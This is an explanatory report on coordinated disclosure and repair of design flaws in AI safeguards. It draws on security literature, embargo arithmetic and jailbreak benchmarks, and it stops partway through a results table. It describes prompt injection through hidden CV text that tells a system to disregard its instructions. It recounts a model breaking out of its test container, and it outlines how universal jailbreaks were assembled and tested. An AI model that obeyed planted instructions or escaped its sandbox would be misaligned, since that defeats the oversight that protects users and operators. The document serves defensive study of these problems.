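# Coordinated disclosure and repair of design flaws in AI control mechanisms

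## Design flaws in AI control mechanisms and the practice of coordinated disclosure

A control mechanism is anything a developer builds into or around an AI system to limit what the system does. One example is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Others are classifiers (smaller models that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous), permissions that determine which tools and files a system can use, monitoring of its activity, and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to have no route to the outside. People outside the companies that build these mechanisms find weaknesses in them, and then have to decide whom to tell and when.

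The standard practice in software security is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a weakness first tells those who can repair it, and publishes after a fix or an agreed date. The practice developed around products in which a weakness usually sits in particular lines of code that a known company can correct. But many weaknesses in AI control mechanisms come back in new forms after each patch, and they often affect several developers' models at once, so it is far from clear how much of the software practice carries over.

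### Whom a control mechanism guards against

The most familiar control mechanisms, usually called safeguards, guard against misuse by users. If someone asks a chatbot how to culture a dangerous pathogen, refusal training should lead the model to decline. If it does not, a classifier should catch the answer before the user sees it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

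In other cases the user is innocent and the danger comes from a third party. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter whose AI system scores CVs against job requirements. One candidate hides text in their CV telling the system to disregard its instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the system acts on this text, the candidate has carried out a prompt injection without having access to the system. Developers try to prevent this by training the model to follow rules about whose instructions count, and by putting filters and permissions around it.

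An AI agent, a system that runs code and uses tools over many steps, can also exceed the authority that its operators gave it. Sandboxes and monitoring exist largely for this case. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, retells an episode from the safety documentation that Anthropic published for its model Mythos Preview in April 2026. A researcher evaluating the model learned from an unexpected email that it had broken out of its container. The episode is good evidence that the container had a gap, but because it happened in a test, it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do in ordinary use.

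The sorting matters for disclosure because secrecy works better against some kinds of exploitation than others. Anyone with an account can use a jailbreak, so withholding the method keeps it from people who could not have found it themselves. Someone who plants an instruction needs no account, and the people harmed may be customers of a company that built a product on someone else's model. When an AI system finds a gap in its own sandbox, withholding the finding from the public does little to stop the system from finding the gap again.

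### What counts as a flaw

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. US law has a broader definition, which appears in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers any feature of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A gap in a sandbox clearly fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a model's trained tendency to refuse is a "security control" under the statute.

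Some researchers concluded that AI needed its own vocabulary. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposed a separate disclosure process for algorithmic flaws, including those unrelated to security. *FLARE-AI*, a proposal by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) for a shared reporting form, also uses "flaw" as the broadest term. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system, and an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard and vulnerability are both defined as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability", usually with software threats in mind.

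The recruiter's system illustrates all four. It acts on hidden text, which is a flaw, and also a vulnerability because a dishonest candidate can exploit it. When an unqualified candidate gets an interview this way, that is an incident. If the system misread honest CVs because of their layout, that would be a hazard with no attacker involved.

Under these definitions, a flaw exists only relative to a policy, and for AI systems the policy is often in dispute. Anyone would agree that a database is broken if it exposes its password file to strangers, but a model that explains the history of a nerve agent in some detail may violate one developer's policy and comply with another's. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of a reportable flaw involves normative choices about acceptable AI behaviour.

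### Implementation bugs and design flaws

An implementation bug is a mistake in carrying out a sound design. For example, a programmer might leave one folder off the list of folders that a sandbox should block, and adding it fixes the problem. A design flaw is a weakness in how the mechanism works, so patching one instance leaves others open. Readers can rarely tell from a single report whether a problem is a bug or a design flaw, because nearly every report describes only one instance.

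Three tests help to tell them apart:

1. Does the weakness recur in variants after a patch?
2. Does it appear in the models of several developers?
3. Does repair need retraining or redesign, as opposed to a corrected line?

Meeting only one of these tests is weak evidence of a design flaw. A weakness may recur because the patch was careless, or appear in several companies' systems because they copied the same faulty library. A developer may also retrain a model for reasons unrelated to the depth of the fault. But these alternative explanations differ from test to test, so a weakness that meets all of the tests is very probably a design flaw.

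Whether a flaw affects several developers is especially important for AI. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar systems. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), Appel explains that developers train their models on similar data or use similar architectures. Neither text measures how often this leads to shared flaws, but the mechanism is plausible. It differs from the spread of flaws through a copied library because two companies can arrive at the same flaw without sharing any code.

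The same kind of control mechanism can have both implementation errors and design flaws. A sandbox can fail because of one wrong setting, or because its designers gave the agent a tool that needs a connection outside the sandbox to work. A classifier can have a bug in the code that feeds it text, and it can also have blind spots that result from its training.

### Prompt injection and the three tests

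Prompt injection is the clearest case of a design flaw. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by contrasting it with an older problem, SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a website carelessly pastes a visitor's text straight into a command, a malicious visitor can type something that the database executes. Parameterised queries properly fix this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so the engine can never interpret the text as a command.

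A large language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and other information. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and it receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the candidate's CV as one stream. Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train the model to give priority to the genuine ones, or mark which parts of the stream are data. David C describes all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it.

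Prompt injection can recur after a fix because a filter can block a known phrase, but an attacker has endless ways to rephrase it. It also affects models from different companies, because current language models all rely on next-token prediction. There is no corrected line of code that repairs it. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers mitigated SQL injection, and he wants designers to assume that the model can be confused and to limit the damage.

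In practice that means redesigning the system around the model. David C borrows from security engineering the idea of a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant that reads email from strangers could then use only the tools its owner would let strangers use. This would make email assistants less useful, since people want them to read messages and act on them.

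David C bases this argument on how the models work and reports no measurements of his own. The argument supports the conclusion that current models cannot be guaranteed to resist prompt injection, but experiments are needed to determine how often an attack succeeds against a well-defended system and how much a given repair helps.

SQL injection persisted for years even though it had a clean remedy. Researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches had pushed the industry towards safer defaults. Reports about individual websites could not have ended it on their own, because each report fixed one vulnerability while programmers elsewhere were introducing new ones.

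### How software flaws reach the public

Someone who finds a flaw in software can keep quiet about it or tell only the vendor (the organisation that makes or maintains the product). Vendors long preferred such secrecy. Shayne Longpre, in the Stanford HAI article, recalls a time when software companies "didn't want to hear about security bugs either". When a flaw is kept secret, the vendor may do nothing, or may issue a silent fix, which corrects the flaw without mentioning it, so fewer customers install the new version. Secrecy also depends on nobody else finding the flaw, and in CERT/CC's experience, if one person can find it, so can somebody else.

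Full disclosure is the opposite course, in which the finder publishes everything at once. This alerts users and gives the vendor a strong reason to act quickly, but it alerts attackers at the same time. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy exists.

Coordinated disclosure is the compromise, and CERT/CC defines its purpose as reducing the adversary's advantage while someone repairs the vulnerability. CERT/CC describes it as a process in which participants keep asking what they should do and who else needs to know, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". It does not claim to have an optimal formula, and calls disclosure a "wicked problem", one with incomplete, contradictory and changing requirements. Economists and security researchers have also used mathematics to study when an embargo helps defenders more than attackers.

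The steps of coordinated disclosure are fairly settled. CERT/CC adapts them from the international standard ISO/IEC 30111. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (CISA, 2026), which five organisations from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom produced that July, adds detail on the vendor's role.

The finder sends a report to the vendor, or to a coordinator if the vendor is hard to reach. The vendor acknowledges it, preferably within a set time such as two or three business days. The vendor then triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. Meanwhile, those who know about the flaw keep it from the public for an agreed period, called an embargo. The vendor develops a fix, which CISA and its partners advise showing to the finder to make sure that it works. The vendor then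 publishes an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and tells customers what to do. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the vendor and the finder to publish at the same time. Customers remain exposed to the now-public flaw until they install the fix.

CISA and its partners do not prescribe a length for the embargo, which can be a fixed period, a minimum or maximum, or a default that the parties renegotiate. They caution that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw independently, and that every additional participant makes a leak more likely. They also tell vendors to look for other flaws of the same class after fixing the reported one, and to formally notify senior management when a class keeps recurring. This advice is the closest the software tradition comes to addressing design flaws, but it assumes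 that the vendor knows how to eliminate the class.

Two standards help the participants describe vulnerabilities consistently. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier gives one specific vulnerability a number and a public record, so that vendors, customers and governments know they are discussing the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, and CISA and its partners encourage vendors to become authorities for their own products. The record should name the root cause and include a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which converts judgements about a flaw's technical impact and the likelihood of exploitation into a number between 0 and 10. The score alone does not determine the order of repair. CISA uses another method, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, to help set priorities for US federal civilian agencies.

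### CERT/CC and cases with many vendors

Carnegie Mellon University describes CERT/CC, which is part of its Software Engineering Institute, as the world's first computer security incident response team. According to CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide*, its original charter was to be a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities, provide a channel between the experts working on them, do research, and serve as a model for other response teams. Much of its value to a finder and a vendor who distrust each other is that it has no product of its own to protect in most of the cases it handles. In 2004 it caused controversy by telling people to use a different browser while the most popular one had an unrepaired flaw.

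A coordinator matters most when one flaw affects many vendors. If they all talk to each other directly, *n* vendors need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels, which is 45 for ten vendors and 435 for thirty. With a coordinator, each vendor needs only one. Vendors also finish their fixes at different times. One that finishes early wants to protect its customers immediately, but publishing its fix may show attackers where to look in the other vendors' products. Several chip makers faced these difficulties with the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in 2018.

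In all such cases CERT/CC could at least list the vendors, but in machine learning it met a case where it could not. Its vulnerability note VU#425163 concerns classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. All of these classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make the classifier get them wrong. CERT/CC had to decide whom to contact. The inventors of gradient descent had deployed nothing, and another paper from them would not repair any product. The developers who had deployed such classifiers were the right people in principle, but CERT/CC could not find them all, or even tell which products contained one. It concluded that the traditional model, in which the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit some problems in AI.

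### Where AI systems fit the practice badly

Triage depends on the vendor being able to reproduce the flaw. With ordinary software, the vendor can usually do this by following the finder's instructions, but a language model can respond differently to the same request. If a harmful response appears once in a thousand attempts, a vendor that tries the request a hundred times will see nothing wrong about nine times in ten, and may close a valid report. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about a model's outputs to include how often the undesirable output occurs across relevant prompts. This is sensible, but it requires more work from an unpaid finder than a software report does.

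For the same reason, it is hard to say when a flaw is "fixed". If each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A repair that lowers *p* from 10 per cent to 1 per cent is a large improvement, and it raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from ten to a hundred. But an attacker who makes a hundred attempts still has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers and defenders both learn from failures. David C points out that an attacker who has to refine an attack leaves a trail of failed calls, which monitoring can detect. Still, if an embargo ends "when the fix is ready", somebody has to decide what success rate is low enough.

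A flaw may appear when a model is used in one setting but not in another that has an additional filter. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people reach through a website, a programming interface, or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told them that repairing a flaw requires knowing the model, the version, the route of access and the user's location (because laws differ), but most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

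The same spread makes it hard to decide whom to include in an embargo. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the Software Engineering Institute, says that someone who finds a problem in one system is not looking across all the vendors and integrators that may share the same structural weakness. Longpre and Appel add that companies often build models into their products without the public's knowledge, so nobody has a complete list of companies to warn.

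Deploying a fix can be easier than for much traditional software. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every customer, much as CERT/CC finds that providers of online services often get fixes to most customers quickly. Deployment is much harder for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. CERT/CC's nearest comparison is a household device that needs new firmware or physical replacement, but even that understates the difficulty, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot recall or update the downloaded copies. Coordinated disclosure for these models therefore largely lacks its last step, deployment, which removes a good part of the case for delaying publication.

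Identifiers have adapted faster than other parts of disclosure practice. In 2021, the Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* still treated assigning CVE identifiers to machine learning flaws as a "what if". By July 2026, according to McIlvenny, her institute could issue CVE identifiers and vulnerability notes for flaws reported through the new form. It is less clear what one identifier should cover when the flaw is a tendency that many models share to different degrees.

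Assigning a number to a flaw also does not ensure that the right people hear of it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw, and they suspect commercial motives. Anyone who finds a flaw and wants every affected developer to know must therefore report it to each one separately, on a different form each time, and many people do not. Longpre told Stanford HAI that people either email the developer and never hear of the flaw again or announce it on social media, so in practice they still choose between secrecy and full disclosure.

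## Theory: when publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers

Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while the military says that loose lips sink ships. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to the Full Disclosure mailing list, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asked how both could be true. The paper he was announcing, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, contrasts open-source software with military defences. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, summarise his reasoning that openness favours defenders in software because flaws are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of a flaw can repair it. An army that published the location of its land mines, however, would help the enemy and learn little from outsiders in return.

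Swire rates the factors in his model "high" or "low", without numbers. One factor especially relevant to AI is L, which stands for how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Unlike an attacker crossing a minefield, someone probing a chatbot can see the result of every attempt within seconds and try again. L is therefore high, and how a safeguard works should not stay secret for long.

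Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's conclusion that cybersecurity and physical security do not necessarily differ. He replied that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not know when someone has broken into their computer. A developer who keeps a flaw secret and sees no sign of exploitation therefore cannot conclude that no one has exploited it. Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the security motive for secrecy from the competitive one. An AI developer can easily have both motives and has good reason to mention only security.

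### Whether finding flaws pays

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) questioned the assumption, behind nearly all disclosure policy, that users are better off when a well-meaning researcher finds and reports a flaw. Many users install fixes late or never, and the announcement of a fix shows attackers where to look. Reporting a flaw therefore causes some break-ins, and it prevents others only if attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

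Rescorla puts this as a choice between two costs. Let C_pub be the cost of break-ins after the flaw becomes public, C_priv the cost of break-ins while only a few attackers know about it, and p_r the probability that attackers rediscover it. Disclosure costs C_pub for certain. Silence costs nothing if nobody rediscovers the flaw. If attackers do, silence costs C_priv + C_pub, since someone eventually notices the attacks and the flaw becomes public anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if

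p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If private exploitation does as much damage as public exploitation, p_r must exceed 50 per cent. If it does a tenth as much, p_r must exceed 91 per cent. Rescorla thinks private exploitation usually does less damage, because few attackers know about the flaw and heavy use of it would alert a watchful administrator. He mentions estimates that a privately known flaw leaks after about a month, but admits that good data are lacking.

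He then tried to estimate p_r from 1,391 vulnerabilities in a public database. If people find flaws roughly at random from a limited pool, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and the rate of discovery should fall. Rescorla found little sign of this. He grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Even on the reading of the data most favourable to disclosure, the pool had a half-life of about 2.5 years (a later passage of the paper gives 3.5). He could not rule out that the pool stayed the same size, in which case the chance that an attacker finds any particular flaw is tiny.

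Even if attackers would eventually find every flaw (p_r = 1), disclosure is not automatically better, because, as Rescorla points out, harm in the future is preferable to the same harm now. Economists express this preference with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cost 12 per cent more than discovery by a researcher for disclosure to be worthwhile. At 12 per cent a year, it would have to cost about 52 per cent more. Rescorla doubts that the difference is that large.

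Embarrassing disclosures might push vendors to write better software in the first place, but Rescorla deliberately leaves this possible benefit out of his argument because he knows of no good data for it. It could be the main benefit of disclosing a design flaw, since redesign is expensive and a developer may need pressure to do it.

### How often attackers find the same flaw

Rescorla's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that finders search at random. Simon (2004) objected in a reply on a cryptography mailing list, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that in his experience the flaws he found were strongly correlated with those others were likely to find. Rescorla answered that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that researchers had not studied enough.

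A year later, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* measured how often different people independently found the same flaw. Microsoft's security bulletins credit the people who report each flaw. Ozment looked for flaws with more than one credited finder and used the finders' reports or emails to confirm that they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.69 per cent) were confirmed as independent rediscoveries. In one case the second report reached Microsoft nine days after the first. In another it came more than two years later, and Microsoft still had not released a patch.

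As Ozment says, this is probably an underestimate. Microsoft may not have credited every finder, and a rediscovery counted only if it happened before the patch, which usually took less than three months. The figure also covers only people who reported their findings to Microsoft, so it doesn't directly measure rediscovery by attackers. Still, 7.69 per cent is well below the 50 per cent that Rescorla's inequality requires when private and public exploitation do equal damage. Ozment refuted the claim that rediscovery is negligible, but he did not show that disclosure does more good than harm in a typical case.

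His explanations of why searches overlap may be more useful for AI than the figure itself. Finders use similar tools. When someone discovers a new class of flaw, others look for instances of it in popular products. The security-critical part of a product may also be small enough that everybody searches the same place. All three reasons apply to chatbots, where millions of people have the same tool, an ordinary text box, and tend to imitate new kinds of jailbreaks.

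For a design flaw, the probability of rediscovery also depends on what counts as the same flaw. Two people will seldom write the same jailbreak word for word, so p_r for any particular wording is close to zero, and a developer gains very little by blocking the reported wording. But the chance that an attacker finds some wording that exploits the same weakness may be close to one. Reporting is therefore much more valuable if the developer repairs the weakness and not just the instance. Miller (2004) argued in the same mailing-list discussion that developers of ordinary software do better when they search for the common problem and repair every case, because treating flaws as isolated defects may leave many similar ones behind. His argument, like CISA's similar advice to vendors, assumes that somebody knows how to repair the common problem.

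Attackers also differ from one another. In the discussion, Rescorla quotes Arnold Reinhold, who complained that the original argument treated them as a single group. Reinhold expected the most dangerous attackers, such as hostile governments and organised criminals, to save flaws for later use. If he is right, C_priv could be large even when few attacks are visible, and Rescorla's watchful administrator would see nothing until it was too late.

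### How long an embargo should last

Publication also changes how quickly the vendor works. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a "social planner", such as CERT/CC, that gives the vendor a protected period to fix a flaw before publishing it. The vendor bears the cost of hurrying but only part of the damage to its customers, so without a deadline it takes too long. According to Ozment, who describes an earlier version of the model, neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is best for society. The planner should set a deadline shorter than the vendor would like and should sometimes accept the attacks that follow when the vendor misses it. This result holds even if some users never install the patch.

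Ozment also criticises the model for not properly weighing the harm from early disclosure against the risk of rediscovery. He cites separate empirical work by Arora and others, which found that immediate disclosure makes vendors more likely to produce a patch and quicker to do so, but also increases attacks. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concluded that the best deadline varies with the cost of the patch, the risk and the users affected. They also found that when a flaw affects several vendors, no disclosure policy can guarantee that all of them will release a patch. This is a problem for transferable flaws, which affect the models of several AI developers.

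A simple example brings out the trade-off. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a fix takes F days, and attackers independently rediscover the flaw at a constant rate r per day, so that they need 1/r days on average. The probability that they have found it by day t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding this probability up over the whole embargo gives the expected number of exposed days, on which attackers have the flaw and users do not have the fix:

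exposed days = F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r.

Suppose a fix takes 90 days under embargo. If attackers need 180 days on average (r = 1/180), the expected exposure is about 19 days. If they need only 10 days on average (r = 1/10), it is about 80 days. If immediate publication would force the developer to finish in 30 days, everyone would be exposed for those 30 days. The embargo would then give less exposure than publication in the first case and more in the second. The two policies give equal expected exposure when attackers need about 103 days on average.

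The comparison treats all exposed days alike, although a day on which everyone has the method is probably worse than a day on which only a few attackers do. Rescorla distinguishes these cases as public and private exploitation. If a public day does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a private one, the embargo results in less harm even against the fast attackers. But users who know about a flaw can protect themselves, for example by disconnecting an AI agent from their email, which makes public days less harmful. A fix that a developer rushes out in 30 days may also be worse than one that takes 90.

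Ozment's figure of 7.69 per cent allows a rough estimate for ordinary software. He does not claim that it is the probability of rediscovery within 90 days, but if it were, r would be about 1/1,100 and the expected exposure would be under four days. A 90-day embargo would then be easy to defend. This estimate should not be applied to jailbreaks, because many more people are trying to find them and finding them takes much less skill.

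### What AI-assisted search changes

Ozment's data come from a time when people did the searching. If AI systems make flaws easier to find, attackers should find them sooner. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* describes a game between software vendors, users and a hacker in which disclosing a vulnerability can be the best policy only when the hacker needs little effort to search for an unknown one. Easier searching should therefore strengthen the case for disclosure.

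The embargo model leads to the same conclusion, at least if only attackers benefit from AI systems. When the average time to rediscovery falls from 180 days to 90, the expected exposure under a 90-day embargo rises from 19 days to 33, making the embargo slightly worse than publication with a 30-day fix. But if defenders also use AI systems and halve the time needed for a fix to 45 days, the exposure falls to just under 10 days. The result therefore depends heavily on which side speeds up more. Developers might automate most of the repair for many implementation bugs, but faster search does little to shorten the slowest part of fixing a design flaw that requires retraining or a new architecture.

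OpenAI expects its procedures for disclosing flaws it discovers in other organisations' software to "change substantially" as security testing becomes more automated. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) gives the growing capability of AI systems as the reason for adopting a policy on such flaws. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI declines to commit to strict publication timelines. It usually waits for the vendor's consent, but may publish without it if there is credible evidence of active exploitation or if the vendor has not acted diligently. These documents are evidence of what one developer expects, but much weaker evidence about how long an embargo can safely last, because the policy contains no estimate of how quickly attackers rediscover flaws. The policy also does not cover flaws in OpenAI's own models.

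### Many attempts and many models

Rediscovery is only part of the attacker's advantage. Rescorla cites Ross Anderson's argument that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favours the attacker, who needs to find only one, while the defender needs to find them all. Repeated attempts against a language model also favour the attacker. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, 1,000 attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

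An attacker can also choose among models. Suppose there are four, and each independently resists a certain attack with probability 0.9. All four resist it with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so an attacker who tries them all succeeds at least once about a third of the time. An attacker who knows which model is weakest can go straight to it. One developer's repair may do little to reduce misuse while a comparable model remains unrepaired, which is a good reason to tell every affected developer.

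These figures assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often untrue. Suppose a safeguard always blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and fails one time in ten on the remaining 1 per cent. The average success rate for attacks is again 0.1 per cent. But an attacker who tries one randomly chosen request 1,000 times has only about a 1 per cent chance of ever succeeding, because repetition does not help with requests that the safeguard always blocks. The average success rate is therefore not enough to work out how much repetition helps an attacker.

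Models are not independent either. In the extreme case, four models share exactly the same flaw, so they either all resist an attack or all fail. The probability that all four resist is then 90 per cent rather than 66. This looks better for defenders, but they have no safe model to fall back on when the attack works. The shared flaw also makes a single report more valuable, provided that it reaches all four developers.

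Developers who host their own models can keep logs, ban accounts and change the safeguard for every customer at once, which the arithmetic leaves out. When an open-weight model runs on the attacker's own computer, the developer has no logs and no accounts to ban. Suppose that each attempt on a hosted model succeeds with probability 0.1 per cent, as before, but each failure now has a 1 per cent chance of getting the account banned. The attacker succeeds before a ban with probability 0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01), or about 9 per cent, and so needs about 11 accounts on average. Even a monitor that catches only 1 failure in 100 is therefore a serious obstacle, unless new accounts are cheap. These rates are invented, and measurements of what attackers actually spend are more informative.

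### When the repair is only partial

In the embargo example, the fix ends the danger. But the first repair to a design flaw may only make the flaw harder to exploit, and the full remedy may have to wait for a redesign. If so, publishing the flaw when the embargo ends gives attackers something they can still use.

Suppose that the first repair halves the harm, so that each day of exposure after it counts as half a day, and that a redesign removes the flaw after 365 days. The other numbers stay the same. The table compares expected exposure over the year, again only as an illustration.

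| Policy | Attackers need 180 days on average | Attackers need 10 days on average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Publish everything at once; partial fix on day 30 | 198 | 198 |
| Partial fix on day 90; publish everything then | 157 | 218 |
| Partial fix on day 90; withhold the method until the redesign | 114 | 218 |

If attackers are slow to find the method themselves, withholding it reduces exposure by about 43 days compared with publishing it on day 90. If they are fast, withholding it makes practically no difference, because they almost certainly have it already. Immediate publication is then best, as long as it forces an earlier repair.

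The table does not account for the possibility that outside researchers who know the method may help the developer find a better remedy. In the slow case, publishing everything on day 90 would have to bring the redesign forward by about 85 days to break even. That might be realistic for a flaw that many researchers can study productively, and unrealistic for one that only the developer can repair. In either case, the parties should not publish everything just because a first fix has arrived.

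### Why AI may favour attackers more than software does

Shevlane and Dafoe reached a related conclusion from the debate over GPT-2, a text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the larger versions because it feared they would be used to mass-produce fake text. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the release also drew on that field. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that partial publication was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against malicious uses.

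Shevlane and Dafoe object that both sides borrowed from a field where conditions unusually favour defenders. A software vendor can often write a patch within weeks that fully removes the vulnerability and spreads automatically over the internet. Misuse of AI more often exploits social habits. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can remove the habit of recognising people by their voices. Detection is of limited help because attackers can train an AI system to evade the detector, and monitoring every telephone call would be expensive and intrusive.

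Shevlane and Dafoe also ask who would have had the knowledge without publication. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers and may well make the discovery themselves, while most wrongdoers would not. In that case, publication helps attackers more than it helps defenders. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so this is not a complete argument against publication.

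Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is conceptual and contains no measured rates of attack or repair. It also concerns research that gives people a new capability, such as generating convincing text. A flaw in a hosted model's safeguards is different because the developer controls the system that needs repair, so the comparison with software fits it better than it fits voice fraud. But they also ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system", and for many AI safeguards it is.

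In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple, fully effective countermeasure other than giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible for publishing the method, but publication was normal in his own field, computer security. A design flaw in an AI safeguard likewise has no easy repair, although the developer of a hosted model can at least apply a fix centrally instead of changing locks one by one.

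### How much detail, and for whom

If a complete repair is not available, the finder and the developer have to decide what to publish as well as when. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected to a claim he attributed to Swire's article, that disclosure cannot both help and hurt security. He wrote that the claim assumes disclosure covers every detail, and that supporters of disclosure do not recommend this. There is some evidence that the amount of detail matters. Rescorla cites work by Browne and colleagues that found relatively few break-ins at computer systems when only a description of a vulnerability was public, and a dramatic increase once tools to exploit it became available.

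Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A ready-made tool widens the zone to include people with hardly any skill. The exact wording of a working jailbreak is such a tool, because anyone can copy it into a chat window. A statement that a certain class of safeguard fails under certain conditions, with a measured failure rate, is much less useful to a novice, though it may be enough for an expert to work out the attack.

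Defenders need different amounts of detail. The model's developer needs the full method to reproduce the flaw and test a repair. Other developers need enough detail to check whether their own models have the flaw. A company that has built an email assistant on someone else's model mostly needs to know what the assistant can no longer be trusted with. It can then restrict the assistant's privileges, as David C recommends for prompt injection. A public warning can give the company that information without including a working attack.

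The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that receive the full method. If 30 organisations receive it and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it during the embargo, the probability of at least one leak is about 26 per cent. In the embargo model, a higher risk of leaks has the same effect as faster attackers. A coordinator can reduce the risk by sending the full method only to organisations that can repair the flaw and a less detailed warning to the rest.

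People who find flaws often defend full publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise each researcher can use the others as an excuse to publish. Their argument does not justify indefinite secrecy, though, because outsiders who never see the method cannot check a developer's claim to have repaired the flaw. Giving the method to a few independent testers would allow such a check without giving it to every attacker.

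## Experiments: the cost of breaking safeguards and the success of repairs

Experiments have measured how hard it is for attackers to find a flaw and how well developers can repair one. The first partly determines how much publishing a flaw helps attackers, and the second determines how much a private report helps defenders. The results are not easy to combine because experimenters usually measure the two on different systems and with attackers of different strength.

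### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the same attacks on four leading models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compiled a catalogue of 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. They took most of the ideas from published papers, code repositories and online forums, but rewrote them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known attacks. The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) assembled another 500 by hand.

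The team tested the attacks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Testing every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so they tested in three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75 per cent of the domain's full set of 72. An attack that passed the last round in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

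| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-built attacks | Total | Cost per random find |
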